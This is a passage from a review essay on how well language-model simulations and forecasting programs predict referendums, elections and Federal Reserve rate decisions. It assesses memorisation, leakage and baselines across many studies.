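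GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen scored clearly above that 70%, and Command A scored somewhat above it. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek were about level with it, and Grok was below. DeepSeek scored close to 70% because its votes matched the government's recommendation 89% of the time, so a user could get much the same accuracy by reading the recommendation in the booklet.

### Did the models remember the results?

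GPT-5.4 agreed with Swiss voters on 47 of 48 proposals, including 12 of the 13 close ones. That is hard to explain unless the model remembered results. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the close votes, on an electronic identity law in September 2025, passed with 50.4%. Voters had rejected an earlier version in 2021. A short summary of the new law could not tell a reader whether it would get 50.4% or 49.6%. Every prompt also included the title and date of the vote, which would make it easy for a model to connect the proposal with news reports of the outcome.

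Barmettler calls memory the most serious problem for these scores and checks for it in the usual way, by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Command A agreed with voters on 80% of earlier proposals and 75% of later ones, and Llama on 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, which Barmettler takes as evidence that memory is not the only explanation for the scores.

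The check covers only eight later votes per model, too few to support a firm conclusion. Command A's 75% is six out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 93% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The model may have become no better than chance on new proposals, or it may have improved. Showing reliably that a rate had fallen from 80% to 60% would take about 35 new votes, or about four years' worth at Switzerland's average of 8.7 a year over the past decade. More importantly, Barmettler gives no figures on later votes for GPT-5.4 or Claude, the two models whose scores most need explaining.

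Barmettler also argues that a model that had memorized the results would give the same answer in every language, and Llama and Mistral did not. This is good evidence that those two models weren't recalling the results. But the two most accurate models were also the most consistent across languages, as they would be if they had memorized the results.

A simple extra check would be to ask each model directly for the result of each vote. Another would be to use more obscure votes. Labud and colleagues count close to 100 referendums in the Swiss cantons in 2025 alone, including one in Uri on protecting the ptarmigan and the mountain hare. A few years of these would give a sample large enough to show whether a model is less accurate on votes held after its release.

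### The same politics in a questionnaire

Other studies have found that language models lean left when they answer political questionnaires. Barmettler tested whether this lean carries over to referendums, using Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 policy questions to compare the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house.

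On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most of the eight models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour on the referendums, though with only eight models the test could have detected only a strong link.

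Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when given a specific bill and its costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a cautious model ends up further from them. This may be right, but the questionnaire is also fairly specific. One question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the questionnaire gave the models arguments for and against each proposal, which the referendum summaries did not include. It also allowed four answers instead of two, and Barmettler acknowledges that the effect of this difference is hard to isolate.

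Memory of the results could produce the same pattern, because a model that simply repeated them would agree most with the parties that were most often on the winning side. Parties that usually side with the government, such as the Centre party, have an advantage there. Barmettler argues that memory could not produce the pattern because knowing the results doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, but it does if the model repeats them. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, since DeepSeek agreed with the government far more often than with the voters.

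Whatever its cause, the shift means that a pollster who corrects a model's referendum answers for a left-wing lean measured on a questionnaire could easily make those answers less accurate.

### The Czech Republic and Germany

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) replayed the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with four OpenAI models and the profiles of 3,880 survey participants. Each profile had ten facts, including age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but no political opinions. They asked the models directly for the probability that each person would vote and the probability that the person would choose each party.

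To get the vote shares, the researchers multiplied each participant's two probabilities and added up the products for each party. Someone with a 50% chance of voting and a 40% chance of choosing a given party if they vote adds 0.2 votes to that party's total. This is a sensible way to handle turnout if the model can estimate it. The smallest model could not, and gave 61% of the participants a 0% chance of voting.

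The best simulations missed the parties' official vote shares by about 2.5 points on average, which is within the range of errors in the last polls before the election. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, it missed by only 0.5 points. All four models had training data from at least two years after the election, so GPT-4.1 could answer from memory, and nobody knows how much memory also helped the simulations.

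Neruda and colleagues value the method for the structure it recovers, such as which parties draw on the same kinds of voters. In GPT-4o's simulation, support for the two main opposition coalitions rose and fell together across profiles (a correlation of 0.76), while support for the populist party ANO tended to fall as support for one of those coalitions rose (−0.81). A separate panel study of voters who switched parties found a similar divide, but Czech commentators also wrote about it at length, so the model may have learned it from them. Neruda and colleagues call elections an unusually easy case because so much text links people's backgrounds to their votes.

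In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) had GPT-3.5 predict how participants in a study of Germany's 2017 election had voted. The predictions were poor, even though the election was four years older than the Czech one and the voter profiles were richer, with party attachments and views on issues such as immigration. The model predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left party. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for typical partisans but poor for people whose choice depended on a mix of considerations.

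The 2017 result was almost certainly in GPT-3.5's training data, so a model can fail to reproduce a result it was trained on when it answers as one person at a time. Another study of German opinion, *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024), also included a direct question about the 2017 percentages, which helps separate a model's ability to recall the result from its ability to reproduce it by answering as individual voters.

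von der Heyde and colleagues suggest that the failure may have to do with Germany's many parties, its tactical voters and the small share of online text in German. The Czech results make this less convincing, since Czech is a smaller language and the country also has many parties. Newer models, the use of probabilities, or a better memory of the result could each explain why the Czech replay did better. The two benchmarks differed as well: the German study compared the model with what survey participants said about their votes, while the Czech one also used official results.

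### American presidential elections

Much of the accuracy in the American replays came from data on real people. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replayed the 2020 election state by state, using a pool of about a million Twitter users. With users drawn at random, the open model Qwen2.5 predicted the winner correctly in 26 of 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia). Matching the sample to each state's mix of sex, age, race, party and ideology raised this to 43. The party and ideology figures came from the 2020 wave of the American National Election Studies. Adding the users' own posts brought the total to 46, and a sample ten times larger brought it to 47.

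The simulation, which used about 300,000 simulated voters, predicted the 2020 winner correctly in 47 of 51 cases. Predicting the same winner as in 2016 would have been right in 46, because only five states changed sides. The simulation's error on the two-party vote share was about 7 points across all states and 4 points in the 15 battleground states.

Zhang and colleagues removed posts from November 2020 onwards so that the profiles would not reveal the election result, but this did not remove what the models had learned in training. GPT-4o-mini's estimates of vote shares in the battleground states were slightly less accurate when the profiles included earlier posts. The researchers suggest that, without the posts, the model was drawing partly on its knowledge of the election.

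Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, used GPT-4o to replay the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections with 6,571 participants from the same survey. When the model answered from demographic personas, it got eight states wrong in each year. It did better than that suggests, because the participants' own reported votes also put the wrong candidate ahead in eight states. A sample of about 130 people per state is a poor guide to a close race, even when the answers are real.

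Telling the model to consider each state's voting history cut its errors to two states in 2016 and one in 2020. But GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so that history could include the election it was predicting. Jiang and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the model's predictions and past vote shares, with weights fitted to the 2016 result. The best fit gave 88% of the weight to past votes and 12% to the model. It missed two states in 2020, but its accuracy was due mostly to the past votes.

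In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) replayed the 2020 and 2024 elections by breaking the prediction into steps. They also used the American National Election Studies and raised the concern that models remember the 2020 election. Their simulations exaggerated the differences between groups of voters.

The *FlockVote* replay of 2024, which got six of seven swing states right, is the least vulnerable of these to leakage. Its main model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max, dates from April 2024, so its training data could not have included the November results. However, Zhou and colleagues made several choices by looking at real results and polls. They added education to the personas because it corrected the predicted 2020 winner in Wisconsin, though it made the predicted vote shares in California, Georgia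 and Michigan less accurate. They added religion because it brought the predictions closer to polls from September 2024.

The choice of model mattered even more, and they describe their own as "fortuitous". In Georgia, the April version of Qwen-Max put Trump ahead by 10 points, while the September version, given the same prompt, put Harris ahead by 16. Wording also had a large effect. Across eight neutral versions of the background text, Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36% to 59%. With this much variation, researchers could choose a set-up that fits a known result, even unintentionally. The seven swing states are also less evidence than they seem, because their results tend to shift in the same direction, and Trump won all of them in 2024.

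### Referendums elsewhere

There seem to be hardly any replays of referendums outside Switzerland. There is no well-known replay of Brexit or of any American state ballot measure. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment on three California ballot measures in 2024, but it tested whether a chatbot could inform voters, not whether it could predict their votes.

The closest example is a Brazilian study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2026), which took policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked citizens which they preferred. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models did better than assuming that each person always backs the proposals of the candidate on their own political side. That assumption is a harder baseline to beat than chance, so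 the result suggests that the models learned some of the ways in which people depart from their party. The models are also less likely to have memorised the answers, because newspapers don't report how individual participants chose between policies.

Nobody held a binding vote on those policies, though, and the result of a real referendum depends on its rules as well as on voters' preferences. In June 2025, Italians voted on five proposals about labour law and citizenship. Labud and colleagues report that most of those who voted supported all five. The government had asked citizens to stay at home, and none of the proposals took effect because turnout fell short of the required 50%. Even a perfect prediction of the yes share, used alone to forecast the result, would have wrongly suggested that all five would pass.

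## Forecasts made before the vote

A forward test rules out leakage and tuning to known results, which affected the *FlockVote* replay. It also limits researchers to what a campaign would have at the time, such as last year's survey data and a guess about turnout. For these reasons, it is the strongest design for testing whether a model can predict votes.

Testing models on forecasts made before the vote still has drawbacks. Each test usually covers a single election, and the errors often go in the same direction across races, so 14 races in one election are weaker evidence than 14 separate elections. Researchers can also record several forecasts in advance and later highlight the most accurate one.

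### The European Parliament, June 2024

The largest forward test with personas covered all 27 European Union countries. *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to predict how 26,047 real people would vote in the 2024 European Parliament elections. They had answered Eurobarometer, an EU-wide survey, a year earlier. Each prompt listed the parties standing in the person's country and gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, class and type of area. It also gave their interest in politics, left-right position, trust in the EU, and view on whether the EU should take more decisions. The model had to name a party or answer "No" for not voting.

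The predictions mostly failed. The model predicted an average turnout of 83% across countries, but actual turnout averaged 49%. It correctly predicted which party would come first in only 11 of the 27 countries, and its average error on a party's vote share was between 7 and 15 percentage points. That is a very large error in countries where many parties get less than 15% of the vote.

The answer format may explain some of the error on turnout. The model had to give one answer per person, so anyone it rated more likely than not to vote would count as a certain voter. Neruda and colleagues avoided this in their Czech replay by asking for probabilities. Repeating the EU-wide turnout from 2019, about 51%, would have been far more accurate than using the model.

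The model was more accurate in Western countries with widely used languages, and less accurate in Eastern Europe, especially where people speak Slavic languages. It predicted high turnout nearly everywhere, so its turnout predictions were closest where real turnout was high. Its errors were smaller for green and left-wing parties than for others. It underestimated support for the far right in Germany, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024).

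Using the local language generally made the turnout predictions worse, except in Poland, where they were already bad in English. Predicted vote shares became less accurate in German and Swedish and slightly more accurate in French and Polish.

When von der Heyde and colleagues removed the four attitudes and left only demographics, the predictions of both turnout and vote shares got worse. So the method depends on survey data about people's attitudes. The most useful surveys ask about the election and its issues, but they usually come out after the vote, so a forecaster has to choose between recent data and detailed data.

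Two other models did no better overall. Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout even more, though its errors on vote shares were smaller. Meta released the model in July 2024, after the election, so its predictions were not strictly forecasts. Mistral 7B could not do the task and gave answers such as "Difficult to say with certainty".

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight tested GPT-6, a much newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, on the US Senate elections of November 2026. It also prepared its personas more carefully than the fairly simple European ones. It adjusted a table of 21 million combinations of traits to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas from the table for each of 14 states. GPT-6 estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate, and Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before the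 election.

The forecasts did somewhat worse than the polling averages from the same day. All the figures below, except those in the last row, are in points on the margin between the two parties.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Spread that remains without the lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners right | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

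The third row follows from the first two. The lean is the average miss with its sign kept, and the spread is the typical miss that would remain after shifting every forecast by that average. They are related by

RMSE² = lean² + spread².

For the synthetic respondents, 8.3² − 5.7² = 68.89 − 32.49 = 36.40, and the square root is about 6.0. For the polls, 6.4² − 3.8² = 40.96 − 14.44 = 26.52, and the square root is about 5.1.

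About two-thirds of the gap in squared error therefore comes from the larger Republican lean. With the lean removed, the synthetic respondents were only a little worse than the polls at distinguishing between states. With 14 races, each spread is uncertain by about a point, so the remaining difference could easily be chance. But nobody could have removed the lean before the vote, because its size and direction weren't yet known. The personas also already reflected how people had voted in 2024, which made it much easier to distinguish between states.

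Turnout may explain part of the lean. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, describes a survey weighted so that all adults had favoured Trump by 1.5 points in 2024. Those who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Harris by 5.2 points. Personas that match the 2024 result would therefore be too Republican for 2026 unless the forecast also predicted who would not vote.

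Verasight also compared the synthetic respondents with a large survey of actual voters. The synthetic respondents mostly matched which groups leaned towards each party (the correlation was 0.79) but understated the differences between groups. The errors were largest for young people, for independents who lean towards neither party, and for people who had not voted in 2024. A persona without a party or a past vote gives the model little information to predict from. This mattered in 2026 because voters who had skipped the 2024 election backed Democrats for the House by 71% to 25%.

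The scores are based on preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the election. Later counting could change the root-mean-square errors and possibly a winner. It would not change the 1.9-point gap between the two leans, because any change in a state's result shifts both forecasts' errors by the same amount.

Polls were also an easier baseline to beat than usual. By Morris's count, they had their fourth-largest miss since 1998, and underestimated Democrats by about 9 points in the Texas and North Carolina Senate races. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organisations in up to six close Senate races and found that the average miss on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson.

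The synthetic forecasts were slightly less accurate than the polls, in a year when the polls themselves did badly. They also relied partly on surveys, since Pew's party figures come from interviews. The test will have a second part, because Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before the study's results came out.

### The national House vote

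A second team, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), tried to improve the personas themselves in *Polling Without People*. Each persona has a biography and memories of important events, and works through the stages that psychologists think people go through when they answer a survey question. Some personas, chosen at random, form a judgement from current news, while others retrieve an opinion without seeing any news. The researchers ran one weekly wave for the 2026 House elections, then used a standard statistical method that pools information across similar people and places and weights the result to match the population.

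Personas with the extra detail gave an estimate more favourable to the Democrats than personas with only demographics. The final estimate was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues used the polls as their benchmark and described a persistent leftward bias.

The synthetic estimate looks more accurate when compared with the result instead of the polls. Ten days after the election, Morris reported that Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 14 points. That margin would make the synthetic estimate about 5 points too high and the polling average about 5 points too low, so polling error would account for half of the 10-point gap between them.

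This is still weak evidence for the method, because it is one national figure with a large margin of uncertainty. In the same election, Verasight's synthetic respondents leaned almost 6 points towards the Republicans, while these respondents leaned about 5 points towards the Democrats. The offices were different, but a gap that large suggests that the direction of the error depends on the model and the set-up, so no standard correction applies.

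Two members of this team had published a more favourable result before the 2024 presidential election. In *The 2024 U.S. Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, Cerina and Duch (2024) found that their AI-based estimates of the candidates' vote shares were broadly interchangeable with those of other pollsters. However, as the House example illustrates, agreement with polls can differ from agreement with the vote.

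### Six models in one by-election

In June 2026, the constituency of Makerfield in Greater Manchester held a by-election for the British parliament. The Labour candidate was Andy Burnham, the region's mayor, who could challenge for prime minister if he won. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) describes how researchers gave six models the same synthetic electorate of 42,265 voters, built from census data. Each voter was a one-line persona giving age, sex, ethnicity and level of deprivation. The prompt also included a page on the contest, national polls and recent local results, and listed the 14 candidates in random order. Because of the cost, the researchers ran two of the models on only 1% of the electorate.

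Burnham won with 54.8%, ahead of the right-wing party Reform UK on 34.5%. Four of the six models had predicted that Reform would be ahead. Forecasts of Reform's share ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%, although every model was given the same voters and instructions. GPT-5.4-mini came closest, with 60.7% for Burnham. The method would have looked impressive if the researchers had run only that model, but they had no basis on the day for trusting it over the others.

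All the models predicted the familiar pattern of older people and men voting more for Reform. Most of what they missed was specific to this contest. More in Common (2026), a British polling organisation, found that many voters treated their ballot as a choice of prime minister and voted tactically to an unusual degree. A new party, Restore Britain, took 6.8% of the vote but barely appeared in the simulations. It had formed only in February 2026, probably too late to be in the models' training data.

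People who were following the race, by contrast, expected Burnham to win. Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026), posted after the polls closed and before the result, gives his chances on two forecasting sites. They were 94% that afternoon on Polymarket, where people bet on events, and 88.3% on Metaculus, where people forecast without money, when its forecast closed the day before.

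### Candidates' popularity in 2024

Asking a model directly for percentages avoids the problem of building personas, but it can produce the same kind of lean. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers that nine model set-ups gave almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The prompt asked each model to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers compared the averages with five polls from the campaign.

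All nine models overestimated Harris's popularity. Their median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo estimated it at over 80%. The errors for Trump were 5 to 10 points, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the model and the poll. Harris had been fairly unpopular before she became the candidate, so the models weren't simply repeating old polls of her.

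The comparison isn't exact because an exit poll covers voters, while three of the five polls covered all adults. This might explain a few points, but not a figure of 80% when the polls were close to an even split. The averages also hide some variation over time. In September, one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Harris 42%.

Web search did not consistently help, even though current polls were easy to find. Some models refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. If the models that refused would have made different predictions from those that answered, the results do not represent models in general.

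*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen et al., 2025) found that many models also refused to predict the winner. The study inferred their predicted vote from their answers about exit polls. For example, suppose a model estimates that 80% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 50% of all voters would name a certain issue as most important. Those estimates imply an even race.

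### Models as ordinary forecasters

That study used early models and a simple prompt. The forecasting programs of 2026 search the news repeatedly and often combine several models. They predict events much better than synthetic respondents have predicted votes.

Metaculus regularly runs tournaments between such programs and ten professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one with 99 shared questions in early 2026. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the programs could not copy them. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is

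100 × ln(programs' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best programs as a team averaged −20, which corresponds to giving the real outcome 50% when the professionals gave it 61%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the latest round, a difference of well under 1% in the probabilities. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program in the summer.

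These scores cover questions on many subjects. In the spring, politics, geopolitics and elections were three of the 17 categories, which also included space and cryptocurrencies. The clearest testimony on political questions comes from the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close (de Neufville, 2026). Programs held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville has worked with a company that makes one of these programs, but the leaderboard is public.

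ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute lists the same limitation. The Metaculus tournaments, which collect new human forecasts each time, also suggest that the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

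That accuracy may not extend to every question a campaign would ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first, among the abilities that still need testing. An example is whether a town would approve closing its main street if delivery vans were exempt. The probability that a measure will pass also doesn't show how the vote will split or voters' reasons.

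### Forecasts still need polls

An ordinary forecaster's accuracy in elections depends on the available information, much of which comes from polls. A model gets some of this polling information directly from published results and the rest from news reports and betting market prices, since traders have read the same polls.

ForecastBench gives some idea of how much seeing a good market price helps a model's forecasts. Half of its questions come from forecasting sites, and many prompts include the site's current price or probability. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the benchmark's basic models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate once Dominus allowed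 for the number of entries.

The basic models had no search tools, so a better-equipped program would lose less accuracy without the market price. The superforecasters also had the prices. Still, these results make it hard to tell how much of a system's accuracy comes from its own forecasting and how much from the price. A program that is as accurate as the market is useful to someone who would otherwise have to find and interpret the market, but it may add little information beyond the price.

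A model that relies on markets or polls can also inherit their mistakes. In 2026 a model that relied on the House polls would have predicted a Democratic lead of about 9 points, 5 too low. Morris found that among people interviewed who said they would definitely vote, Democrats led by 15.2 points, close to the 14-point result. In his account, pollsters had mostly reached the right people but misjudged which of them would turn out. Pollsters can discover such an error by re-examining real answers, but a synthetic sample contains no new answers to examine. The Democratic pollster John Hagner makes this complaint in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*: "you're asking the machine to tell you what you already believe."

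*The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) also reports that rising costs have reduced the number of high-quality polls relative to cheap online ones and left some states and localities without reliable data. Fraud makes the cheap polls less trustworthy, and a model that searches the web may also find fabricated polls. If campaigns replaced their own polling with model forecasts, the models would have less polling data to use.

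The problem is worst for small votes. A Senate race has dozens of polls and an active betting market, while a town's vote about its main street probably has neither. A model can still use the results of similar votes elsewhere and local newspaper coverage. That may be enough for a sensible probability, but the tournaments provide little evidence either way because most of their questions are about events that many people already follow.

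## Simulations of committees and legislatures

Committee members and legislators are rarely polled, but they are known individuals who may have years of speeches and votes on record. A model can use these to simulate a particular central banker or legislator, whereas most synthetic voters represent only a type of voter.

A harder problem is that members don't decide their votes independently. They bargain beforehand, follow party instructions, or drop an objection to make the committee look united. A model can therefore predict a member's opinion correctly and still get the vote wrong.

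Much of the research simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed). Its twelve voting members are seven Fed governors and five regional Reserve Bank presidents. They meet eight times a year to decide whether to raise, hold or lower rates.

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, tested how much policymakers' public statements help a model imitate them. They collected 24,333 statements by 17 Fed policymakers and had GPT-4o-mini answer questions as each of them. When the prompts included only a biography, the answers were so alike that a simple classifier identified the policymaker only 13% of the time, against 6% by chance. Adding three relevant past statements to each prompt raised this to 48%.

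### A simulated meeting, step by step

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, had GPT-4o play all twelve voting members. A meeting runs as follows:

1. The program collects economic figures as they stood before the meeting, the committee's last statement, news, recent speeches and reports on each region.
2. Each agent receives a profile of one member, with a biography, usual policy leaning and recent public comments.
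3. Each agent privately recommends an interest rate and states its confidence.
4. The chair describes the main problem without naming a rate. The members then give their reading of the economy, with junior members first so that senior ones influence them less.
5. The chair sums up, and each member names a preferred rate.
6. The chair proposes a rate. Members signal support, discomfort or an intention to dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal.
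7. The members vote. The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the result is the median of the members' preferred rates.

The stated confidence determines how far a member can be persuaded. The program turns a confidence of c into a spread around the preferred rate of

σ = 25 × (1 − c) ÷ c basis points,

where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A member who is 50% confident has a spread of 25 basis points, and one who is 80% confident has a spread of about 6. Suppose both prefer 4.50% and hear an argument for 4.25% that itself has a spread of 25. By the standard rule for combining uncertain estimates, the first moves halfway, to about 4.38%, and the second moves by less than 2 basis points.

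### How often the simulations are right

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the idea, replayed the Federal Reserve's eight rate-setting meetings of 2018. Five agents played voting members, one played an economist who drafted three options, and one played a lawyer who reviewed them. The agents formed private views, presented them, debated and voted. Their decision matched the real one at six of the eight meetings.

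That is a weak result, because in 2018 the Fed alternated between holding and raising rates. Predicting the opposite of the previous decision would have been right all eight times. The agents also had information that a real forecaster would not have had. They read internal staff papers that the Fed releases only after five years. The sample profile of Jerome Powell, then the chair, for May 2018 also includes the viewpoint "Keep interest rates unchanged", which is how he voted.

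Hou and colleagues did much better with FedSight. Their best version correctly predicted the decisions at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%), and at the remaining meeting it got the direction of the move right but the size wrong. FedSight uses only three voting agents, each representing a type of policymaker, such as a "Regional Pragmatist".

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) reports a much lower score, an F1 of 0.476 over 60 meetings. Its seven agents range from strongly hawkish (inclined to raise rates) to strongly dovish (inclined to lower them). Each agent receives the others' predictions and reasons and revises its own for up to ten rounds.

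**F1** combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of some outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Takano and colleagues' model predicted six cuts and was right about four, for a precision of 67%. There were 15 actual cuts, so its recall was 27%. Its F1 score was 0.38 for cuts, 0.47 for rises and 0.58 for holds, with an average of 0.476.

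The model was right at 31 of 60 meetings, while always predicting a hold would have been right at 30. The model's advantage looks larger in F1 score, because always predicting a hold scores zero on rises and cuts and so averages only 0.22 across the three outcomes. The model is more useful for spotting changes, though it found only 11 of the 30 changes.

The largest test is Kazinnik and Sinclair's, with 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each one, they reset the simulation to the real interest rate and the real membership, so errors could not accumulate. Here are all five results next to the simplest baseline:

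| Study | Meetings | Right | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 in 2018 | 75% | 50% |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 in 2023–2024 | 94% | 56% |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 from 2000–2025 | 52% | 50% |
| Helm and Dassori | 2022–2025 | 69% | 47% |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 from 2000–2026 | 91% | 66% |

### Why the scores differ so much

The choice of meetings explains much of the difference in results. The Fed tends to make the same decision at many meetings in a row, so predicting that it would repeat its last decision would have given the right direction at 12 of FedSight's 16 meetings. Over 2022–2025 the same rule would have been right at 25 of 32 meetings, or 78%, which is better than Helm and Dassori's personas did. (They also found that their index moves about three quarters ahead of the interest rate, which may make it a poor guide to a single meeting.)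 Takano and colleagues, by contrast, say they left out any meeting whose decision matched the one before or after it. On that description, predicting a repeat would be wrong every time, so their test is much harder.

The agents also had different information. Takano and colleagues predicted each decision two weeks ahead from inflation, unemployment, the last two decisions and a summary of regional conditions. FedSight's agents used data from two days before the meeting, including each policymaker's own published forecast of the interest rate and the odds implied by interest-rate futures.

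Those futures are the most important baseline for anyone with money at stake. The contracts pay out according to the average interest rate in a given month, so their price reflects what traders expect. If the rate is now 4.25% and the contract for the month after a meeting implies 4.05%, traders are pricing in four-fifths of a quarter-point cut, which people usually read as an 80% chance of one. One FedSight agent converts these prices into probabilities for the others. The simulated committee got 93.75% of directions right, compared with 62.5% for a statistical model called an ordinal random forest. But Hou and colleagues report no score for the futures alone, so these results don't show whether the committee added anything to the market's forecast.

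Memory of past decisions may also have helped, as with the Swiss referendums. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o directly, it gave the correct rate change for 97% of the meetings they studied. They argue that the simulation did not use this knowledge, because some of its largest errors were for famous meetings and its average error was about the same for meetings before and after the model's training data ended.

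But the recent results are less impressive when compared with a baseline that always predicts no change. From September 2023 to June 2026, the simulation got the direction right at 18 of 23 meetings. The baseline would have been right at 17, because the Fed changed rates at only six. The simulation's average error was 8.7 basis points, compared with 7.6 for the baseline. A lack of memorized outcomes need not explain this, because the simulation was about equally accurate in 2015–2019, long before the training data ended. It often predicts a change one meeting too early or too late, which hurts its accuracy more relative to the baseline when the Fed rarely changes rates.

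The simulation has also made a few forecasts in advance. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes a run that settled on a rate of 4.42% hours before the July 2025 meeting. The Fed kept its range of 4.25% to 4.5%, so a forecast of no change would have done as well. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a cut that month and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. Each forecast was only 12.5 basis points off, just enough to count as a predicted change. A corrected version of the program gets both meetings right, but they ran it afterwards.

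Since July 2026, they have planned to publish each forecast about a week before the meeting, along with the odds on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket. Those odds should be hard to beat. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment are about as accurate as the consensus of professional forecasters.

### What debate adds

Simulated debate seems to add little or nothing to accuracy. Kazinnik and Sinclair fed the agents' private views into a mathematical voting model instead of having the agents debate. This version predicted the right direction at 93.1% of meetings, against 90.8% with debate, and its average error was slightly smaller (7.5 basis points against 8.3). Almost all the accuracy came from the agents' profiles and the data.

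Takano and colleagues found that debate helped, with F1 rising from 0.415 before it to 0.476 after. The difference is small, since correctly predicting the rate change at two more meetings would account for the whole gain in average recall. Their own counts show that debate made the agents more biased towards holding rates, although they conclude the opposite. Votes to hold rose from 234 to 296 out of 420, while only half of the real decisions were holds.

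Debate reliably produces agreement in these simulations. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the chair's opening or the first round of discussion, dissent rose by about 40%. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated groups drifted towards consensus unless the researchers prompted them otherwise. Real committees do this too, so the drift can look realistic, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how many members will object.

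Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that, over the long run, the agents dissent about as often as real members do, in 4 to 8% of votes. The average amount of dissent is therefore an input. The simulation does predict who dissents at a particular meeting, but these predictions were not stable. For the same committee and the same four scenarios for 2026, the text of the paper's appendix reports about 1.9 dissents per meeting, mostly from doves who wanted cuts, while the appendix tables, apparently from an earlier version of the program, show about 0.4, mostly from hawks.

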